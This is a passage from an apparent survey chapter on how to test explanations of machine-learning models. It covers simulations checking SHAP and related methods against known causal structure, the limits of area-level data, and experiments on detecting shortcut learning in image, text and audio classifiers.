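Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that a heatmap is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They define an explanation as a written description of a model's behavior that predicts its output on new images and that an experiment can refute. They used the developers' own analyses of a published colorectal cancer risk model to write such a description, then tried to refute it.

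They built a slide viewer that displays the model's risk score for whatever square of tissue the user selects. By sliding the square a little, the user can bring a new feature into view while keeping most of the old tissue. They tested three claims:

| Feature brought into view | Predicted effect on risk | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Lower | Higher |
| Immune cells | Lower | Higher here, lower in many other places |
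| Fat cells mingled with tumour | Higher | Higher, consistently |

The failure on healthy glands matters in practice because a slide with little tumour and many glands could receive a high risk score. The test uses only unaltered tissue, so its images are realistic. However, it cannot change one part of the tissue at a time, because a sliding square loses tissue on one side as it gains it on the other. The user also chooses where to look, so the test can refute a claim that something always holds but cannot estimate how often it fails.

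Schirris and colleagues scored explanations over many images by having GPT-4o, now an old model, describe each of 132 tiles and then use a written explanation to guess whether the risk model had rated the tile high or low. With an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels, GPT-4o scored 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The detailed explanation and a one-line version, in which tumour raises the score and immune cells lower it, both scored 0.62. On the 29 tiles with the most extreme ratings, they scored 0.79 and 0.77. The procedure can reject an irrelevant explanation, but it could not tell the detailed explanation from the one-line version, and both include the claim about immune cells that the slide viewer had contradicted.

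## Simulations that test explanations of population data

Analysts of population data can change a number in the table and rerun the model to see what the model uses, much as an experimenter can plant a token in a comment or move a tumour from one slide to another. But readers of these explanations usually want to know what causes the disease, and researchers cannot raise a county's smoking rate to find out. They therefore simulate populations by writing equations in which some variables cause others and generating data from them. They then train a model on the data and compare its explanation with the equations. Simulated populations are simpler than real ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on real data.

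### Four global methods

Permutation importance shuffles column *j* among the rows and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance = error after shuffling column *j* − error before

Partial dependence sets column *j* to the same value *t* in all *n* rows and averages the predictions. Repeating this for many values of *t* gives a curve:

PD(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*t*, the other columns of row *i*), summed over all rows

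*Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) traces these two methods to 2001 papers by Breiman and Friedman. Both methods change one column without regard to the others, so they can create the same impossible combinations as marginal SHAP.

Accumulated local effects avoid most of these combinations by moving each row only a short distance. The analyst divides the range of column *j* into narrow bins. For the rows in each bin, the analyst changes column *j* from the bin's lower edge to its upper edge and averages the change in prediction. The curve adds up these averages:

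ALE(*t*) = Σ average of [*f*(upper edge) − *f*(lower edge)], summed over the bins up to *t*

Partial dependence and accumulated local effects can give completely different curves. For example, if a model multiplies two standardised columns whose values are always equal, its output is *t*² when both equal *t*. Partial dependence multiplies *t* by the average of the other column, which is zero, so its curve is flat. The accumulated local effects curve is *t*²/2 plus a constant, which is U-shaped but rises half as much as the model's output.

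The fourth method averages the absolute SHAP values of a column over all rows, as in the county ranking for lung cancer.

### How a true cause can score zero

All four methods give zero to a column that the model ignores, at least if SHAP uses marginal averages. There may be good reason for a well-trained model to ignore a true cause.

One reason is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. Suppose smoking damages the arteries and the damage raises a risk score:

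damage = smoking + noise, risk = 2 × damage + noise

One more unit of smoking raises the risk by 2. But once the model knows the damage, smoking adds nothing to the prediction.

A confounder, which influences both an input and the outcome, can also hide a cause. Suppose a treatment lowers risk, but sicker patients get more of it:

risk = 2 × severity − treatment

If severity and treatment are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, each extra unit of treatment goes with half a unit more severity on average. When the data table has no severity column, the expected change in risk per unit of treatment is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. The table below shows the scores when smoking, severity and treatment all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

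| Columns available | Best prediction of risk | Average absolute SHAP value of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, damage | 2 × damage | 0 |
| Smoking | 2 × smoking | 1.6 |
| Treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment, severity | 2 × severity − treatment | 0.8 |

The analyst has to leave out the damage column to avoid the zero for smoking, and add the severity column to avoid the zero for treatment. The scores alone don't show which change is needed. In the kidney simulation by Carriero and colleagues, a missing confounder had the opposite effect and put insulin, which was harmless, at the top of the ranking.

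Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, tested importance scores on 10,000 simulated rows with eight predictors. One predictor, *X*, affected the outcome only through a mediator, *D*. Although *X* had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome, it scored close to zero in linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. In the random forest, nearly all the importance went to *H*, a consequence of the outcome. When Vowels removed *H* and *D*, *X* became important in the regression and the network. In a control dataset with eight independent causes of equal strength, every method scored them equally.

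Vowels calls the forest's scores unpredictable because, without *H*, they favoured *C* and *D* rather than the two direct causes, *K* and *D*. The simulation's equations help explain this, since they imply that the outcome is close to *C* − *D*/2, a formula that accounts for about 97% of its variation. The forest was using a nearly equivalent way to predict the outcome, so its scores are little help in determining which way is causal.

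For early exploration, Vowels instead recommends measuring each variable's association with the outcome separately. This would have found *X*, but also *H*.

### Adding causal knowledge to the scores

Asymmetric Shapley values use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the smoking example, take a person with smoking and damage both equal to 1, so the prediction is 2. The scores depend on the version:

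| Version | Smoking | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional, all orders | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional, smoking always first | 2 | 0 |

The last row credits smoking with its whole effect. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies the same idea to a gene that acts partly through a disease state. The analyst must know the direction of causation in advance, which is easy for genes but much harder for income, housing and smoking.

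In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the causal directions from the data. One algorithm links every pair of variables, deletes the link between any two that are independent once others are known, and then orients the remaining links where it can. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each link. The method then multiplies each column's Shapley value by that column's share of the total causal strength.

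In one simulation, smoking and stress caused lung cancer and also led people to drink coffee, which did not itself cause cancer. Ordinary SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, compared with 3.24 for smoking and 0.36 for stress, while Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of zero. In a second simulation, sleep affected heart risk only through body mass index, and sleep's score rose from 0.32 with ordinary SHAP to 2.24 with Causal SHAP.

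This correction can seriously mislead anyone who wants to know what the model used, because any column without a causal path to the outcome scores zero by definition, even if the model relies on it. Coffee was 2 × smoking + stress plus a little noise, which is close to the formula for cancer risk, so a model could easily use it as a shortcut. Ordinary SHAP may have been detecting that shortcut. Ng and colleagues also took their "ground truth" from SHAP on a reduced set of columns, not from the equations. They assume that no hidden variable affects the data, which is false in the insulin example.

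*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure how much each column contributes to confounding. On synthetic data, the scores concentrated on the true confounders and stayed near zero for noise and for variables that affected only the outcome. The method could help an analyst who is already estimating a specific causal effect, but it doesn't explain a prediction model.

### A simulated childhood

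Explanations can mislead even when the data include every cause. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) used statistics from a Danish cohort to simulate 100,000 children from birth to their 16th birthday. Each child had three fixed characteristics, such as the mother's age, and yearly counts of three kinds of adversity: losses in the family (Loss), socioeconomic hardship (SES) and troubled family dynamics (Dynamic).

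Twelve rules determined who became ill. They covered four patterns that epidemiologists study:

- **Period.** At least one Loss event occurs in the first two years.
- **Repeats.** Dynamic events occur in four or more consecutive years.
- **Order.** The first Dynamic event comes before the first Loss event.
- **Timing.** Loss and SES events occur in the same year.

Each pattern also had two more complex versions. Depending on the rule, between 1.1% and 5.7% of children became ill. The researchers mislabelled some training cases, including a tenth of the ill children, but left the test labels correct.

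They compared logistic regression, XGBoost (which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the last) and four neural networks. For the third Order rule, in which SES events cancel the effect, the network InceptionTime had an average precision of 99.98%, compared with 94.34% for XGBoost and 17.12% for logistic regression. Average precision is the share of flagged children who are really ill, averaged across thresholds. InceptionTime's probabilities were also well calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.02%, compared with about 1.8% from predicting the same 1.8% risk for every child.

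For a simple rule that added up Loss events and gave early ones more weight, SHAP's summary charts correctly showed that only Loss mattered and that its influence faded with age. For the first Order rule, most models' summary charts identified Loss and Dynamic but could not show that their order mattered. Charts for individual children did better, giving negative scores to the missing Dynamic events when a child had a Loss event with no Dynamic event before it.

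The explanations did not correctly reflect the third Order rule. In one ill child, InceptionTime's SHAP values were negative for every Dynamic event, although such an event was necessary for the illness. XGBoost's SHAP values were positive for some Dynamic events and negative for others. Several models gave almost no weight to a protective SES event.

Coupland and colleagues are too strict when they treat credit for later Dynamic events as an error because the rule mentions only the first. Suppose a child has Dynamic events at ages 3 and 5 and a Loss event at age 8, and the baseline is a child with no events. If the event at age 3 is hidden, the child still satisfies the rule because of the event at age 5. The rule's exact Shapley values are 2/3 for the Loss event and 1/6 for each Dynamic event, so even a perfect explanation of a perfect model would credit the second Dynamic event.

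The negative scores are harder to justify. Under this rule, an extra Dynamic event can never prevent the illness, so its exact marginal Shapley value cannot be negative. Either SHAP estimated the values inaccurately, or InceptionTime does not follow the rule on the artificial childhoods that SHAP creates by mixing children's records. High accuracy on realistic records does not rule out the second possibility.

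### When each row is an area

County tables add a problem that none of these simulations contains, because each row describes a group. Take two counties of equal size:

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Share exposed | 20% | 80% |
| Risk if exposed | 5% | 15% |
| Risk if not exposed | 10% | 20% |
| Overall risk | 9% | 16% |

In each county, exposed people have a risk 5 points lower than their unexposed neighbours. But across counties, more exposure goes with more disease, because everyone in County B has a risk 10 points higher for some other reason. Concluding from the county figures that exposed people are at greater risk would be an ecological fallacy.

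A model trained on only the first and last rows of this table learns that risk rises from 9% to 16% as exposure rises from 20% to 80%. With the average of the two counties as the baseline, SHAP gives exposure a score of −3.5 percentage points in County A and +3.5 in County B. These scores are completely faithful to the model. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects curves would also slope upwards.

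No explanation method can recover the true direction of the effect from these two rows, because an effect in the opposite direction could produce the same rows. If exposed people had a risk of 18.3% and unexposed people 6.7% in both counties, the overall risks would still be 9% and 16%. Individual records would show the true direction. A column for background risk could also help, since each county's rate equals the risk of its unexposed people minus 5 points times the share exposed, but analysts rarely have one.

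The result also depends on where the boundaries run. Suppose a region has four neighbourhoods with equal populations:

| Neighbourhood | Exposed | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | 20% | 10% |
| North-east | 40% | 6% |
| South-west | 60% | 16% |
| South-east | 80% | 12% |

If officials divide the region into north and south, the north has 30% exposed and 8% ill, and the south has 70% exposed and 14% ill, so the more exposed half has more illness. If they divide it into west and east, the west has 40% exposed and 13% ill, and the east has 60% exposed and 9% ill. The more exposed half then has less illness, although nobody has moved or changed. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, and *S-maup* (2018) presents a statistical test of how sensitive data are to it.

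Mohammadi and Aslansefat tested a milder change on real data. They added neighbouring districts one at a time to the area covered by a crime model for Hull, in England, and explained the model again after each addition, using a method related to LIME. The three most important predictors stayed the same, which is unsurprising because they did not retrain the model. In Seattle and Chicago, they retrained it after withholding about 1% of the data or less, and the top predictors again stayed the same. These tests extend the outer edge of a map without changing its internal boundaries, so they provide little evidence about redrawn counties.

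### Explanations that include location

The same factor can have different effects in different places. GeoShapley treats a row's coordinates as a single player in the Shapley game and divides the prediction into four parts:

prediction = constant + effect of location + effects of the other columns + interactions between location and each column

The interactions show how a column's effect varies across the map. Li and Peng (2025), in *Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?*, tested this on invented data for a grid of 2,500 cells and for 3,109 real US county shapes. They generated the outcome as

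*y* = 3 + *β*₁*x*₁ + *x*₁² + *β*₂*x*₂ + 2*x*₂ + noise

where *β*₁ and *β*₂ vary smoothly from place to place. They gave the models location information either as coordinates or as Moran eigenvectors, a set of ready-made map patterns that range from broad gradients to fine patchworks. An algorithm computes the patterns from how close the areas are to one another. The table shows the share of variation that each model explained on held-out counties, using the selection of eigenvectors that generally worked best. LightGBM is similar to XGBoost, and TabNet is a neural network for tables.

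| Model | Coordinates | Moran eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.842 | 0.796 |
| LightGBM | 0.931 | 0.894 |
| XGBoost | 0.929 | 0.900 |
| TabNet | 0.948 | 0.889 |

A linear model without location scored 0.471. When models used coordinates, GeoShapley recovered the U-shaped effect of *x*₁, the straight-line effect of *x*₂ and the main features of both maps from every model except the random forest, whose maps were too faint. When models used eigenvectors, false fine-grained patterns appeared. Models with coordinates missed negative spatial autocorrelation, in which neighbouring areas tend to differ, for example when shops or species compete for territory. Li and Peng suggest using eigenvectors in that case.

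Their simulation favours GeoShapley in one important respect. They drew *x*₁ and *x*₂ at random, independently of each other and of location, and omitted no cause of the outcome. In real county tables, income, smoking and air pollution all cluster by region. If a missing cause follows a similar regional pattern, the model can attribute its effect to location or to any column that shares the pattern, and GeoShapley will accurately report that mistaken attribution.

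In *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead change the baseline that SHAP compares each prediction with. They studied how residents of 779 Beijing communities rated their community's resilience after a flood in 2023. For each community, they trained a separate random forest on the 50 nearest communities, giving closer ones more weight. Standard SHAP can use a regional average as the baseline, which inflates all the scores in communities whose predictions are far from that average. Their version uses the weighted average prediction for the neighbours. One community had a predicted resilience of 18.33 and a baseline of 19.10, so its scores add up to −0.77.

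The local baseline answers a different question, namely why a community differs from its neighbours, and it misses whatever they share. If the effect of rainfall were the same everywhere, with weight *w*, the local score would be

score = *w* × (local rainfall − average rainfall nearby)

Subtracting a neighbourhood average removes regional patterns. For example, a storm that hit a whole valley equally would score zero throughout the valley, however much damage it did. Zhao and colleagues found that SHAP values were on average 66.2% less similar between neighbours than the original columns were, and took this as evidence that the causes of resilience vary locally. However, the subtraction could produce a large drop in similarity even if every factor worked the same way everywhere.

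The paper does not test the method on a map with known effects. It checks the method through interviews with 12 officials and residents, which is weak evidence because people can find a reason for almost any result. It says one community's rivers buffered floods, then cites an official's explanation of how rivers made the flooding worse.

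## Experiments on finding shortcuts nobody has named

In the experiments so far, the people judging an explanation already knew the right answer because they had planted the token or written the equations, but a developer who receives a finished model does not. If the developer suspects that an X-ray model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, they can confirm it fairly easily by looking at explanations for images with the tag, then covering the tag and running the model again. Discovering a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder, because the developer has to come across an image that contains it, notice it among everything else the explanation highlights, and realise that it shouldn't matter.

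### A blind test with planted signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of knees, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of children's hands, which a model sorts into five stages of bone development. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

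To check that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many moved to the planted class. More than 85% moved in the shortcut models, compared with fewer than 10% for any signal in the normal models.

They tested three families of explanation:

- **Attribution.** They used plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image) and guided backpropagation (which passes only positive values back through the network).
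- **Concept activation.** This measures how sensitive the output is to a concept that the user names. For the hands, the concepts were six regions that a radiologist inspects, plus the planted signals.
- **Ranking of training examples.** This lists the training images that most affected the model's error on a test image.

The ranking uses influence functions. If ℓ is the model's error on an example, ∇ℓ is its slope with respect to the model's parameters and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, then

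influence of training example *i* = −∇ℓ(test image)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*i*)

This estimates how the error on the test image would change if example *i* counted slightly more in training. The calculation is slow and often inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a linear model trained to imitate the network.

For heatmaps, they computed three scores with a measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high.

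- **Known signal** compares the shortcut model's heatmap for an image that contains the signal with a map that marks only the signal. It should be high.
- **Cause for concern** compares the shortcut model's heatmap with the normal model's for an image without the signal. A high value means that someone who sees only ordinary images gets no warning.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' heatmaps for an image with the signal. A high value means that the normal model would look guilty too.

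The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

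The heatmaps marked the tag when it was in the image, and results for the stripes were similar. The heatmaps missed the blur even when the researchers knew where it was. They also gave false alarms, which are just as serious. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's heatmap had a similarity of 0.76 to the tag-only map for the normal model and 0.71 for the shortcut model, so a highlighted tag there was no evidence that the model used it.

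Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the heatmaps give no warning when the signal is unknown, but the cause-for-concern scores don't establish this. Three of the methods scored below 0.4, which means that the two models' heatmaps differed considerably even on ordinary images. By the paper's definition, this should count in the methods' favour. But the heatmaps of two normal models trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and without that comparison we can't tell from the scores whether a difference is a warning or ordinary variation.

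Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, with fewer false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only the regions of the hand, they found no significant difference between the shortcut and normal models. The ranking of training examples responded to all three signals. When a test image had the signal, more of the top-ranked training images had it too. This helps only someone who picks such a test image and notices what the top-ranked images share. A common summary of these rankings, the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class, was misleading because it rose when the model relied on a shortcut, making a defective model look better.

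Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants learned in advance that the model might rely on spurious signals. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
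|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation rated it a point lower than the normal model, but their rating was 3, the middle of the scale.

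### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed the metrics. Each family of explanation needs its own measure of similarity, so nobody can compare a heatmap's score with a concept's, and no score means "useless". To show this, they built ideal heatmaps and heatmaps of pure noise. The known-signal score was 1.000 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.965 for the noise.

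They replaced the human user with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a shortcut model. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and 0.5 means the classifier found no useful information. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind.

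| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.717 | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| Training examples | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.675 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.744 | 0.595 | 0.720 | 0.569 |

Every score is above 0.5. On the 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even for heatmaps of pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes. Those heatmaps look ordinary to a person.

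The classifier had learned from 70 models with the same signal it then had to detect, and anyone who can build such a collection has already named the shortcut. The result is striking, but it doesn't show that the classifier can discover unnamed shortcuts. A fairer test would use a signal absent from the classifier's training. Cardozo and colleagues show that a shortcut leaves traces in explanations, and they agree that people often cannot see them, so their finding is compatible with the user study. Their criticism of the similarity scores is still right.

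Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. Their main score is the share of altered pixels that fall in the top 10% of the heatmap, so a random map would score about 0.1. They scored only images whose prediction flipped when they added the tag, lines or obstruction.

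SHAP and Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its prediction on a map it generates for each disease, did best. SHAP was excellent on the tags but did poorly on the lines, probably because it scores whole patches and a small tag fits inside one. Sun and colleagues recommend both methods for finding faulty behaviour. But the experimenters knew where the signal was and selected images in which the model relied on it, so they tested only whether the methods could confirm a known shortcut.

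Guided backpropagation had the highest known-signal score for tags in the first X-ray study but did poorly in the second, where it highlighted the signal about equally whether or not the model relied on it. Its high false-alarm scores in the first study point to the same defect.

More recent work suggests that false alarms also occur with text and with methods other than gradients. In tests by Tan and colleagues, attribution methods often highlighted features the model did not use, including the word "peach" inserted into sentences. A highlighted artefact therefore needs a direct test, such as removing it, before anyone concludes that the model relies on it.

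### Clustering many heatmaps

People sometimes discover a shortcut by looking at heatmaps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) The heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tag. Cutting it out weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's label from car to horse.

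Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps this carefully, so the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure the similarity *w*ᵢⱼ between each pair of heatmaps and cluster them.
4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are.
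5. Show examples from each group to a person.

The fourth step uses the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* contains the similarities and *D* has the row sums of *W* on its diagonal. If the heatmaps formed *k* groups with no similarity between groups, exactly *k* eigenvalues of *L* would be zero. In real data, the *k* smallest eigenvalues are small and the next is noticeably larger, so the position of the jump suggests the number of groups.

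For horses, SpRAy found four groups: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. It also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A second classifier, a neural network, needed square images, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

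This is much better evidence of discovery than finding any planted signal, because nobody added the padding as a test. But clustering works best when an artefact always appears in the same place. The tag formed two groups, presumably because its position differs between upright and wide pictures. Tissue on a slide has no standard layout, so even a recurring pen mark might not form a group.

### Explaining similarity instead of a label

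Shortcuts can also enter before anyone chooses a task, when a model learns general features from unlabelled data. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for them by explaining why a model treats two images as similar. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity between two images into contributions from pairs of regions, with one region from each image:

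similarity = Σ *R*ᵢⱼ, summed over regions *i* of the first image and *j* of the second

The researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a medical image model, and trained a classifier on the model's output to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifier scored 88.6% on a measure that gives both classes equal weight. It was right about every image from one source but only 75.2% accurate on the other, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who did not have COVID-19. BiLRP indicated why. PubMedCLIP had treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because both had writing on them. The researchers could see this without knowing the source of the images or using a diagnostic task, but they had to choose which pairs to examine.

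The general-purpose model CLIP also matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Adding a logo to every truck picture reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Kauffmann and colleagues also found a shortcut that isn't tied to any one part of the image, in a simple detector of manufacturing defects. The detector scores a product photograph by its distance from similar photographs of faultless products. Heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, with some attribution spread over the background. They then rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail, and computed attributions for these patterns. The background attribution came mostly from the finest detail. When they switched to a smoother way of resizing the photographs, which removes such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

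The same change of units might have exposed the blurred backgrounds in the blind test, since blur also removes fine detail. But someone has to think of the new units first, and waves would be a poor choice for an effect of colour.

### Patterns that a program can check

Shortcuts are easier to search for in text, because a short program can check for many of them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses such programs to automate the whole search. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote much of the training data, and it reflects their habits. For example, they often added "not" or "never" to contradict a sentence. Pairs that share many words are also more often entailments, so a classifier can learn to count shared words. Counting shared words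 fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

UNMASK works as follows:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads batches from 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. **Clean up.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description. The pipeline merges patterns that are nearly the same.
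3. **Filter.** A statistical test keeps patterns that are associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests. Each association must appear again in a separate 30% of the examples.
4. **Screen the classifier.** The pipeline finds examples that have the pattern but a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier still favours the label associated with the pattern.
5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut.

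The filter measures association by the odds ratio. If *p* is the share of examples with the pattern that have the label, and *q* is the same share among examples without it, then

odds ratio = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*q*/(1 − *q*)]

and 1 means no association. UNMASK required at least 1.5. For language inference, 625 suggestions shrank to 172 distinct patterns, from which it selected ten. The final test confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. The table shows five of the ten, with the average change in BERT's probability, in percentage points, after the edit.

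| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
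| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The last row is weak support for Ravuru and Srivastava's claim that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, though the claim is true in general. The average change was larger than for the pattern above it, which had 78 texts and passed for BERT. But the pattern in the last row is rare, so its test had only 27 texts and, by the paper's estimate, would detect an effect of that size about a third of the time.

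On film reviews, the filter selected words such as "terrible" and "superb", but the final test confirmed none of them (0 of 5 testable patterns on one collection and 0 of 8 on another). The classifier may still use such words. The edit had to keep a negative review negative, so the rewritten text expressed the same opinion in other words, which the classifier also detected. The test therefore measures how much the classifier depends on wording beyond its meaning, which is what a search for shortcuts needs.

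On the toxic comments, UNMASK started from 1,695 suggestions and again selected ten patterns. Six contain identity terms, which cover all the identities marked in the dataset except male and female, although UNMASK had no access to those marks. After edits that removed these terms, BERT's probability of toxicity fell by 43 to 52 points on average. These figures are upper limits, because an edit usually removes every selected pattern in a comment, such as both "Muslim" and an insult. When each edit targeted one pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

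The largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot". Counting them as a spurious pattern is odd because insults are often what makes a comment toxic. The edits can show that a classifier depends on a word, but people still have to decide whether it should depend on that word.

A language model's edits could also change the correct label. One reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved it.

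### What the confirmed patterns are good for

Each pattern is a program, so it can sort the training data into groups for a correction without human labels. On HANS, a test set built so that counting shared words gives wrong answers, the best correction raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 points to 65.0% and RoBERTa's by 4.08 points to about 78.6%.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst. For toxic comments, retraining only the last layer on balanced groups raised it from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier team reached 70.1% with the same correction and groups labelled by people, so the automatically identified groups worked about as well.

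A simpler search that ranked single words by their association with toxicity found insults but no identity terms. With the same correction, its groups gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%. But with a different correction, the single words reached 69.3% and UNMASK's patterns 66.0%, so finding shortcuts better does not always lead to a better repair.

UNMASK may have recalled the negation, word-overlap and identity-term shortcuts instead of discovering them. Researchers had described them years earlier, and GPT-4o's training data very probably included their papers. Planting an arbitrary pattern that no paper mentions, as in the planted-token experiments, would show whether UNMASK can find a shortcut it could not have recalled. The search is still useful, since a full run for language inference cost less than $10 in model fees and any developer would want to check for known shortcuts first.

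Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, developed a similar method for sound. They cut out the moments that most affected a classifier's decision, had six audio-language models describe them, and used another language model to merge the descriptions into a few concepts per class. At least three of the six models had to agree on a concept. In the training data, each target sound came with a second sound, such as laughter with applause. Classifiers learned four of the five pairings as shortcuts, and three of those four were clearly visible in the concepts.

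The fourth was wind in recordings of birds, which the method described only as "continuous sound". The descriptions also contained plain errors, such as calling applause an "explosion". Unlike UNMASK, the method does not edit the recording to confirm that the classifier uses the concept. But users do not need to know the shortcut in advance, and Bolaños and colleagues found "crowd noise" in the applause recordings although they had not selected for it.

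### What each search can never propose

Every search has a vocabulary, and a shortcut outside it stays hidden however much data the search covers:

- **Clustered heatmaps** can reveal only what has a location. A stain or a blur that covers the whole image does not form a distinctive group.
- **Concept activation** covers only concepts that someone supplies. An automatic version, ACE, uses image segments as concepts, but when Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation methods, these isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of images and failed on stripes and blur.
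- **Captions** cover only what the captioning model can recognise and name.
- **UNMASK** covers only patterns that a line of code can check. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the things it misses, which would include most of the house style in Verma's fake-news data.

Searching a network's internal numbers requires no vocabulary. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) identifies shortcuts this way and uses them to retrain the model, without group labels. But Ravuru and Srivastava point out that the result is a direction in the network with no readable form. A developer could therefore repair a model without learning what was wrong with it, and so be unable to fix the data collection.

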